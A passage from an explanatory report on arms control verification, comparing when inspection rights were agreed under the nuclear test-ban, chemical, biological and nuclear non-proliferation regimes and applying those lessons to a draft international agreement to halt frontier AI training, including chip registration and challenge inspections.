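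Supporters cannot change the rule by amendment, because members may propose amendments only after the treaty has entered into force. The states that have ratified hold regular conferences to encourage the others, but the conferences cannot waive the requirement. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2025 conference regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states whose ratification is still needed.

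### What the sensors can do without the treaty

The monitoring network works even though the treaty never took effect. The treaty requires the verification system to be operational at entry into force, as NTI notes, so the signatories had to build it beforehand. They set up a preparatory organisation in November 1996, and by July 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 facilities. States host the stations and share the data voluntarily.

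North Korea's first nuclear explosion, on 9 October 2006, tested the network in practice. The network was still far from complete and the explosion was small, probably less than the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion had been nuclear. Floyd (2026) reports in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network detected all five later North Korean tests. The network can reliably identify explosions above about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

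Inspectors would matter mainly for smaller explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its former test site. China called the accusation "completely groundless". In a second statement that month, Floyd (2026) said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time of the alleged test. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data were not enough to determine their cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

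A state can also muffle a test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity. In rock this might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the American National Academies that Liang cites. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes, which many stations would fail to detect or to distinguish from a small earthquake.

Even if the treaty had been in force, an inspection might not have settled the Lop Nur dispute. The United States would have had to request one soon after the event, because the most useful radioactive gases decay within days or weeks, but it made no public accusation for more than five years. Thirty Council members would have had to approve the request and risk offending China. The coordinates Floyd published put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, too far for a single inspection area to include both. But China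 could not have refused the inspectors, and the prospect of their arrival would have made a secret test riskier.

For now inspectors can only rehearse. They held exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts practised in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd confirmed in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that Russian experts took part. Some participants played the inspected state and others played the governments requesting the inspection.

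Signatories could permit visits before the treaty enters into force. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), urges the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites. Outside experts first suggested this in 2005, but some governments dismissed it then as premature. Voluntary visits would be useful, but a government could cancel them as soon as relations worsened, as Iran did with the access it had voluntarily given nuclear inspectors.

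The provisional arrangement has other weaknesses. In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Funding problems also put the monitoring network at risk (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). Still, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

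### Which failures came from timing

Timing contributed heavily to the failure of biological verification. Governments brought the ban into force before agreeing on inspections, which gave up most of their leverage over one another. But they also chose not to include any duty to add inspections later. The NPT had required inspections and postponed only the details. The biological Convention only provided for a review conference, where members could discuss the matter and leave it unresolved. A firm obligation and a small permanent staff might have led to at least modest inspections, even after a postponement. The American decision of 2001 then ended the best opportunity to add them, and the order of negotiation had not made that decision inevitable.

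Finishing the inspection rules early did not cause the test-ban treaty to fail. Some American senators doubted that verification would work, but they wanted more certainty, not fewer inspection rights. India objected mainly to the treaty's terms on disarmament and to the list of 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Finishing the rules early also had a lasting benefit, because governments knew which stations to build and began building them at once.

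The test-ban treaty never took effect because of its ratification rule. By 2001 more than 65 states had ratified it, enough for it to enter into force under the chemical treaty's rule. Inspectors could then have gone to any of those states, including Britain, France and Russia, though not to the United States or China. But under that rule some of those governments might not have ratified, because they would have had no guarantee that their rivals would be bound.

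Egypt, Israel and North Korea have never joined the chemical treaty, and all three are among the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty before it takes effect. If the chemical negotiators had required the same 44 states to ratify, their Verification Annex would still not be in force.

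## Which approach produced stronger inspection rights

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the broader right when one government suspects another of cheating, and that right is the same in every member state. Under an Additional Protocol, nuclear inspectors can reach a suspicious building sooner and have more practice at it. Governments have also repaired the nuclear rules more than once. The middle column of the table below covers states that have only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the last column shows what the Protocol adds.

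| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with these duties | All 193 members, on the same terms | 47 at the end of 2024 | 137 at the end of 2024 |
| Places open | Routine: declared sites above the thresholds. Challenge: any place in a member's territory | Routine: agreed strategic points. Special: other places, in agreement with the state | Also any building on a nuclear site, other declared places and, to resolve a question, any place the IAEA names |
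| Notice | Routine: 48 or 120 hours at most plants. Challenge: 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours until access | Routine: 24 hours or a week, with some visits unannounced. Special: after consultation | 24 hours, or two hours or less on a nuclear site where inspectors are already working |
| Who can start a visit | Routine: OPCW staff. Challenge: any member state | IAEA staff | IAEA staff |
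| Who can block it | Challenge: three quarters of the Executive Council | Special: the state can withhold agreement, but the Board can then demand access | On a nuclear site, nobody. At places without nuclear material, the state may offer a substitute if it cannot give access |
| Sampling | Challenge: around the perimeter on arrival, inside by negotiation | Nuclear material at measuring points, and environmental samples at declared sites | Environmental samples at the places visited |
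| Ceiling on effort | Routine: two visits a year at most industrial sites, with national limits for some classes. Challenge: no quota, 84 hours each | Routine: yearly person-days for each facility | No numerical limit, but no systematic checking of the new declarations |
| Actual use | 200 industry inspections in 2025, no challenge inspection ever | Regular routine inspections, two attempts at a special inspection | Visits beyond declared facilities, and a broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 |

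### Strength on paper

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors broader access. One member's suspicion is enough to send them to an undeclared barracks or private warehouse, whereas the Additional Protocol requires a question or inconsistency first.

The gap narrows once a team arrives. Under the rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, inspectors must be as unintrusive as an effective and timely inspection allows. Wherever possible, they must start with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

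Nuclear inspectors can give shorter notice, even at undeclared places. But a state must give chemical weapons inspectors some form of access by the deadline, while it may offer nuclear inspectors samples from neighbouring land instead.

The two systems also differ in who can start an inspection. IAEA staff can ask for a visit without waiting for one government to accuse another. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, so the broader chemical right depends on a government willing to make an open accusation.

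The chemical system is clearly ahead on equal treatment, since about a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. But national law can weaken either system. American law restricts chemical inspections, as described earlier, and the U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* forbids any visit under the Protocol that the US government has not authorised. The nuclear restriction matters less, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state and chose what to offer for inspection.

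### Strength in use

Neither organisation has often used its strongest right. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counts only two attempts at a special inspection, in Romania and North Korea.

Nuclear negotiators responded by adding complementary access, which sounds less like an accusation. The OPCW's members kept the challenge inspection rules unchanged and sent inspectors on missions under other procedures. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists such missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions gave inspectors field experience, but none tested whether a government would allow a challenge inspection.

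Many members have also neglected the preparations that the Verification Annex requires. They must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, but by the end of May 2025, 49 of the 193 had offered shorter ones or given no usable answer. They must also name the points of entry where a team may arrive, and 51 had not. Fewer than half had any arrangement for clearing an unscheduled flight, and the 12-hour notice period is of little use if the inspectors' aircraft has no permission to land. 107 members had supplied no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

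The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because they can normally serve no more than seven years. Since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors, which has helped. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex challenge inspection scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

The IAEA had carried out routine inspections for decades when governments strengthened its rights. According to Mullen, around 1990, 15 member states also ran programmes that developed its equipment and trained its inspectors, worth about a fifth of the safeguards department's regular budget. Inspectors therefore already knew how to work in nuclear plants when the Protocol gave them access to more buildings.

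### Strength under refusal

When a government refuses access, inspectors in both systems can only report it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a refusal easier to recognise, because a state that has given no access after 108 hours has plainly broken the rules, whereas a state that resists a special inspection can dispute whether the IAEA needs the extra access. But nobody has tested the 108-hour deadline, and a state could admit the team on time and then keep it out of the room it needs to inspect.

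Syria accepted broader access than either text provides but still hid weapons. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that Syria had amended its chemical declaration 20 times by October 2024.

Other governments may also be unwilling to act on what inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The long delay before the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council is consistent with this complaint, but the Board reported North Korea within weeks in 1993. Such reluctance can weaken a treaty whether its inspection rules were negotiated before or after it entered into force.

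### Did timing cause the differences?

Negotiators finished the chemical weapons inspection rules before any state signed the treaty, and finished the Additional Protocol 27 years after the NPT took effect. Both texts go well beyond what governments accepted in the early 1970s in INFCIRC/153 and the Biological Weapons Convention. The decade of negotiation therefore predicts the strength of the text better than whether governments negotiated it before or after entry into force.

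Wan and colleagues write that the political window depended on "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in calmer ones. That is a good reason not to wait for better relations, but the analysis concerns arms control in general, and intrusive inspections could still be much harder to agree on when relations are poor.

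In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty about domestic politics, for example during a change of leader or social unrest, affects the monitoring states choose. At such times, she argues, states that had expected a rival to deceive them may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while states that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, while Gorbachev was changing the political system, which fits her account of intensive verification.

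Governments may also postpone inspection rights because they disagree about them. According to Mullen, the NPT's drafters deliberately left out the details of safeguards because they wanted many countries to accept the treaty quickly. If governments tend to postpone inspection rights when they cannot agree on them, treaties that postpone these rights will usually have weaker ones, even if the delay itself does not weaken them.

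Inspectors face different problems at nuclear and chemical plants. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can detect without opening a container, and a reactor fuel assembly usually stays available for inspection for at least three to five years. A controlled chemical may exist only briefly before a factory turns it into something else. Chemical plants also switch between products more easily than nuclear plants do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to curb military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

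Differences in membership also have causes other than timing. Brazil and Egypt refuse the Protocol partly because of what other countries do, and they might have refused the same text had it been offered in 1968.

Each system also mixes the two approaches, since the chemical negotiators postponed some inspections and INFCIRC/153 already contained a right to special inspections. The contrast between the systems is therefore weak evidence on its own about the effect of timing.

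### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but that what they see may also help a rival attack the inspected state or build better weapons against it.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming or fighting, and S is the part of that saving available to reward compliance. G is what a cheat gains by arming successfully instead of getting caught. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the agreement can deter cheating when:

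[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain minus the cost of the attempt. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring must have at least a 39 percent chance of exposing it. If a faster technology raises the chance of success to 20 percent and nothing else changes, monitoring needs a 94 percent chance. So inspection rules that were adequate when the treaty was signed can become inadequate even if nobody weakens them.

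In the model, openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

After the Gulf War, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspecting it would have revealed his security arrangements while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of banned weapons, which he no longer had.

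Better procedures can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of intermediate-range missile sites, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility. American experts devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two governments then agreed on a treaty with on-site inspections.

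The trade-off would explain part of the contrast between chemical and nuclear rights. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and Coe and Vaynman use a ban on producing nuclear weapons material as an example of a limit that inspectors could check with relatively little intrusion. A chemical challenge inspection could expose far more because it may go to any military base. It makes sense that, before accepting such inspections, governments asked for managed access and several days to prepare.

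The theory is limited because it starts from two rivals, while the OPCW and IAEA are international organisations that could in principle reveal only whether a state complies and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this but point out that the inspected state would have to trust the organisation. A state may lack that trust, as Iran did when it feared that the United States would learn whatever IAEA inspectors found.

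Another objection is that a government might reject an agreement with excellent inspections because its limits favour a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments pursue agreements for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, and that the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But both sides would have to accept an unequal agreement, which is difficult if each expects to win the arms race.

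They also treat the cost of inspections as negligible compared with the cost of weapons, which is reasonable for a country's total spending. Yet the OPCW had to pause its operations over a shortfall of about €21 million, so governments can underfund an inspectorate even when inspections cost little.

### Which rules gain from early agreement

Changes within one system are better evidence about timing, because the technology and most of the members stay the same. To tighten the exemption for small quantities of nuclear material, the IAEA's Board had to ask each exempt state separately. The OPCW's members could list the Novichoks for everyone at once, because each state had accepted, when it joined, the procedure for changing the list.

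Procedures fall between these cases. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, includes a simplified way to amend its detailed procedures. It also allows higher ceilings on routine inspection if the Board finds them reasonable. But the state concerned must agree to each change. The IAEA introduced early reporting of new facilities this way, although Iran later disputed the change.

Mullen reports that a few states resisted new instruments and cameras because their existing agreements did not mention them, which is a reason to avoid fixing every procedure in advance. But Mullen also warns that when each state negotiates its own arrangements, it can press for milder terms than earlier states accepted, and standards may gradually erode. Mullen still concludes that flexibility is essential, and that visible political support probably protects inspectors better than any written agreement.

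The case for early agreement is therefore strongest for the rights that determine which places inspectors may enter, who can send them and who can stop them. A state that dislikes a later addition can usually stay out of it. The basic rules of managed access need to be ready at the same time, because governments are unlikely to accept inspections of their military bases before they know what they will be allowed to conceal.

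Detailed procedures need a workable first version and room for revision. Technical values can change most often, provided every state has agreed in advance to a revision procedure whose results will bind it. Such revision procedures are rare, at least in environmental treaties.

Agreeing on inspection rights early can also preserve mistakes, such as a delay before challenge inspections that proves too long. The Additional Protocol shows that most states will accept stronger rights later if an experienced organisation asks for them. But Syria never accepted it and Iran never ratified it, and both were hiding nuclear work that inspectors needed to find.

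## What a draft agreement to halt AI training fixes and what it postpones

Governments have not begun to negotiate an AI halt, but researchers have written a complete draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. They present the draft as an illustration that negotiators would change. It borrows from the chemical and nuclear treaties, setting out rights in advance and leaving details for later.

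### The limits on training and chips

The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times that limit, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

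The draft also regulates chips, because a large training run needs many of them. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. States would have to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, at a site declared to a new Coalition Technical Body. They would have 120 days from entry into force to move the chips there and submit a register of their type, number and location. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

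The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at 8-bit precision, which doubles its speed, but is busy only half the time. Sixteen of them would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but needing two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore do some training that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

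### Articles, annexes and later changes

An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would run it from day to day. The draft divides the verification terms as follows:

| Subject | Fixed in the articles | Left to annexes | Open to later change by the Technical Body |
|---|---|---|---|
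| Training | The ban, and on-site approval of medium-sized runs | How to monitor an approved run | FLOP thresholds, permitted techniques, exceptions |
| Existing chips | Declared sites, registers, continuous on-site verification | The exact definition of an AI chip, how to certify that chips have been destroyed | The 16-chip limit, methods of checking what chips are doing |
| New chips | Monitoring from factory to data centre | Which factories and production steps to monitor, and how | Technical definitions and monitoring protocols |
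| Challenge inspections | Council approval, access within 24 hours | Nothing specified | Detailed protocols, lists of approved inspectors |

Scher and colleagues compare the details their draft leaves out to the nuclear safeguards that governments negotiated after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent is mixed, because the delay helped West Germany and Japan weaken routine inspection. The draft does not specify whether governments must finish the annexes before entry into force, and some of the annexes are very important. If an annex defined AI chips narrowly, for example, inspectors could follow only a few of the chips leaving a factory.

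Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft penalizes delay. A factory without working monitoring must stop producing AI chips until the Technical Body declares the monitoring arrangements acceptable. Owners must also switch off existing chips if the Technical Body concludes that it cannot verify their use.

The second rule is weakened because the United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions. Either country could apparently block an order to switch off one of its own data centres. For factories, a veto would instead prolong the halt, because production cannot resume until the Technical Body approves the monitoring.

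The thresholds need to be adjustable because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used. The draft restricts research to slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues expect that some of it may continue.

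Normally the Technical Body proposes changes to the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research, and either Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make such a change at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Suppose researchers found a way to halve the computation that training requires. The Director-General could halve the thresholds the same day, but the old ones would return after 30 days if either Council member withheld its approval.

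Under the chemical treaty's slower procedure for technical changes, adding the Novichoks took about 20 months from the first proposal to entry into force, but no single government could have blocked the addition. A 30-day emergency power gives the two governments time to talk, but it does not help them if they disagree about the danger.

The Council can also amend the articles themselves without the other members' consent. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it, and the draft has no provision for ratification. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A state that disliked an amendment could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or let inspectors watch it disable them. Many governments might hesitate to join on those terms.

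### Who approves a challenge inspection

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but some of their terms are stricter. The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, whereas access under the Convention can take up to five days from the first notice. In the meantime, officials from a member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Chemical inspectors may not search people, but a person leaving an AI site could carry out a few chips in a bag. The Council can also act on the Technical Body's analysis, so an inspection does not depend on one government openly accusing another.

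The approval rule is much weaker. Article X requires the Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and under Article III the Council starts with only the United States and China. Neither article prevents a member from taking part in the decision on an inspection of its own territory. If either country suspected a secret data centre in the other, inspectors could go there only if the suspected country agreed. Each government could also block inspections of its allies.

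A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft therefore copies the name and much of the procedure of that inspection but reverses its default. For inspections between the two countries that matter most, the draft is closer to a nuclear special inspection, but even under nuclear safeguards no single state can stop the IAEA's Board from demanding access.

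The chemical rule would not work unchanged in a council of two. Stopping an inspection would take both members' votes, but the rule bars the two states involved from voting, so nobody could block an American request to inspect China. Each state would therefore have an unconditional right to inspect the other, which both might refuse to accept. A larger council with some neutral members would make the rule workable. But if the Council kept its consensus rule, each new member would also have a veto.

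The draft has other ways to detect cheating. Inspectors would already be at declared sites, and members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence systems. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. These measures might well reveal a hidden data centre, but they would not give inspectors the right to enter it.

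Article XII fills this gap in a dangerous way. A member cannot have a suspect site inspected without the other government's consent, but it may act alone if it has credible evidence of a serious violation. It would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it may sabotage or bomb the facility. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

Article X also leaves out much of what the chemical negotiators spent years settling. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, a number the Council can change, but it does not define a perimeter, set a minimum or maximum length for a visit, or list the tools inspectors may use. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, although the Technical Body would keep lists of approved names. To protect secrets, inspectors must take "absolute care" and report only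 what concerns the agreement. The article has no rules on managed access, so a state would not know in advance which equipment it could cover or which rooms it could close.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest taking the decision to inspect away from governments. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and argue that states avoid requesting a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect. In their proposal, unusual signs in the monitoring data, such as unexplained computing activity, would trigger an inspection automatically.

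This would deal with both the reluctance to accuse and the veto, provided the Council could not block the inspection afterwards. But governments would have to agree on the trigger beforehand. If it were too sensitive, inspectors would keep arriving at compliant data centres, and if it were too lax, a careful cheat could avoid setting it off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the trigger for later work.

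### The staged plan

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed agreement. In Appendix C they describe six stages that could lead to the agreement and beyond it. They call these stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments also begin to track chips and fund research on verification. In the second stage, the governments notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres.

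In the third stage, governments negotiate the ban itself while the two countries test ways of checking what chips are doing. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, governments work on the safety and social problems of superintelligence, and in the sixth they allow its development under continued supervision.

The plan in Appendix C is gradual. Its first three stages contain declarations, notifications and trials, and inspectors acquire binding rights in the fourth, together with the ban. This is closer to the chemical weapons negotiations, in which governments held trial inspections before they signed, than to the nuclear example, in which inspections were binding but narrow at first and widened later. The plan is weak in that nothing obliges governments to move from one stage to the next. Training would continue in the meantime, and the authors warn that verification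 becomes harder as more chips spread around the world.

A second timetable, in Appendix D, covers the registration of chips once the agreement is in force. It starts with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find and could break the ban soonest:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
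| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each monitoring target falls at or just before the day a cluster of exactly the listed size could finish a banned training run. Clusters between the listed sizes have more time to finish one before monitoring begins. A cluster of 900 chips could do so in 13 days, but its target is day 100. The plan therefore depends on work done before entry into force, when governments should already be tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips.

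The timetable in Appendix D also conflicts with Article V, which requires a register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. The appendix expects owners to have reported their clusters by day 100, but allows the authorities about two years to find small clusters that nobody reported. The first registers would probably be incomplete even in countries acting in good faith. Inspectors would then have to check them for completeness, as they did with South Africa's first nuclear inventory. Negotiators could avoid some false accusations by writing the longer period for small clusters into the agreement.

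### Proposals that build up gradually

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share their methods and data. Governments would agree on common safety standards at international summits, and the agency would then begin to monitor compliance, partly with remote checks that do not reveal what a chip is computing. Trial audits and inspections of data centres would come last. Inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

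Delaying full inspections gives inspectors time to learn their work and companies time to see that their secrets are safe. Belfield calls full inspections a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, came 13 years after the agency's founding. A similar wait would be hard to reconcile with a halt to AI training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so at least six cycles would pass in 13 years. They conclude that inspection procedures would need continuous revision, unlike those of the chemical treaty.

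Belfield's proposed agency would help countries develop advanced AI safely, not stop them, and would probably begin without China. Only states that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. That gives countries that depend on imports a strong incentive to comply, but, as with nuclear suppliers' conditions, it has less effect on a country that can make its own chips. The agency could still train inspectors and test equipment for a later halt, though it could not assure the United States or China about the other's data centres.

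IFP, an American think tank, made a more modest proposal in August 2026. It recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. The proposal would include both main powers from the start but create no verification obligation.

Other researchers would impose the limits at once and postpone the decision on when to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) recommends limiting training for an initial five years. During that time, a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

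The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, under which governments committed to research before agreeing on binding cuts. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to postpone the limits themselves. The argument for postponing the exit conditions is that nobody can yet define adequate safety, and several years under a limit would provide better evidence. This does not justify postponing inspection rights, because members would need to know throughout the five years that others were respecting the limit.

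A fixed term would also change the bargaining over inspections. When the agreement came up for renewal, governments could demand better access in return for an extension. But a government that disliked inspections could demand weaker ones, or wait for the agreement to end. Finke recognises a related danger, that companies expecting the limit to expire would spend the final years preparing to expand.

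The proposed notice period for withdrawal is four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The Scher draft requires 12 months' notice and that large clusters be removed or disabled, which gives inspectors far more time to work out what a departing state could do.

### The political position in late 2026

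None of the main public initiatives of 2026 goes as far as the Scher draft. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. The statement calls for developing the means of verification but does not propose who should inspect whom.

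The employees' concern about automated research also exposes a gap in the Scher draft. Its chip monitoring is designed mainly to distinguish training new models from using existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. If models can now do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also need to know what permitted models were being used for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls.

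Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company would have closer access than most arms control inspectors, but they would work under national law and could not reassure a foreign government unless that government trusted them. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even these proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

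Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, Andy Burnham urged nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The announcement leaves open who would carry out those checks and whether they could enter another country's data centres. The United States and China belong to the G20, but its declarations do not bind them, so a right to inspect would still need a treaty.

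## Which inspection rights an AI halt would need from the first day

Inspectors need to arrive quickly, because a banned training run can be over in days and much of the evidence would be files that the operator can delete. This affects which inspection rights have to exist when a halt begins.

### How fast a banned run can finish

Suppose a government secretly starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, on 10,000 H100 chips. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed:

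10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 253,000 seconds, or about 70 hours

With 100,000 chips, the run takes about seven hours. The registration timetable in the draft gives shorter times because it assumes faster, 8-bit arithmetic.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to 120 hours can pass between notice and access. Any cluster of more than about 5,900 chips could start and finish the run in that time. Under the draft's 24-hour limit, a cluster of about 29,000 chips could still finish before inspectors got access. In practice, the run would probably have begun before anyone became suspicious.

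How much time inspectors have also depends on where the ban starts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run at each limit would take:

| Ban begins at | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 70 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 70 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 293 days |

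With a limit of 10²⁷, even the chemical deadlines would be short enough for clusters of these sizes. But developers could legally train models with 50 times as much computation as GPT-4.

### What evidence would remain

Nuclear inspectors who arrive late can still learn a great deal from the traces that enrichment and plutonium separation leave, but a chip that has finished a training run carries no comparable trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that training and ordinary use consist of the same basic arithmetic.

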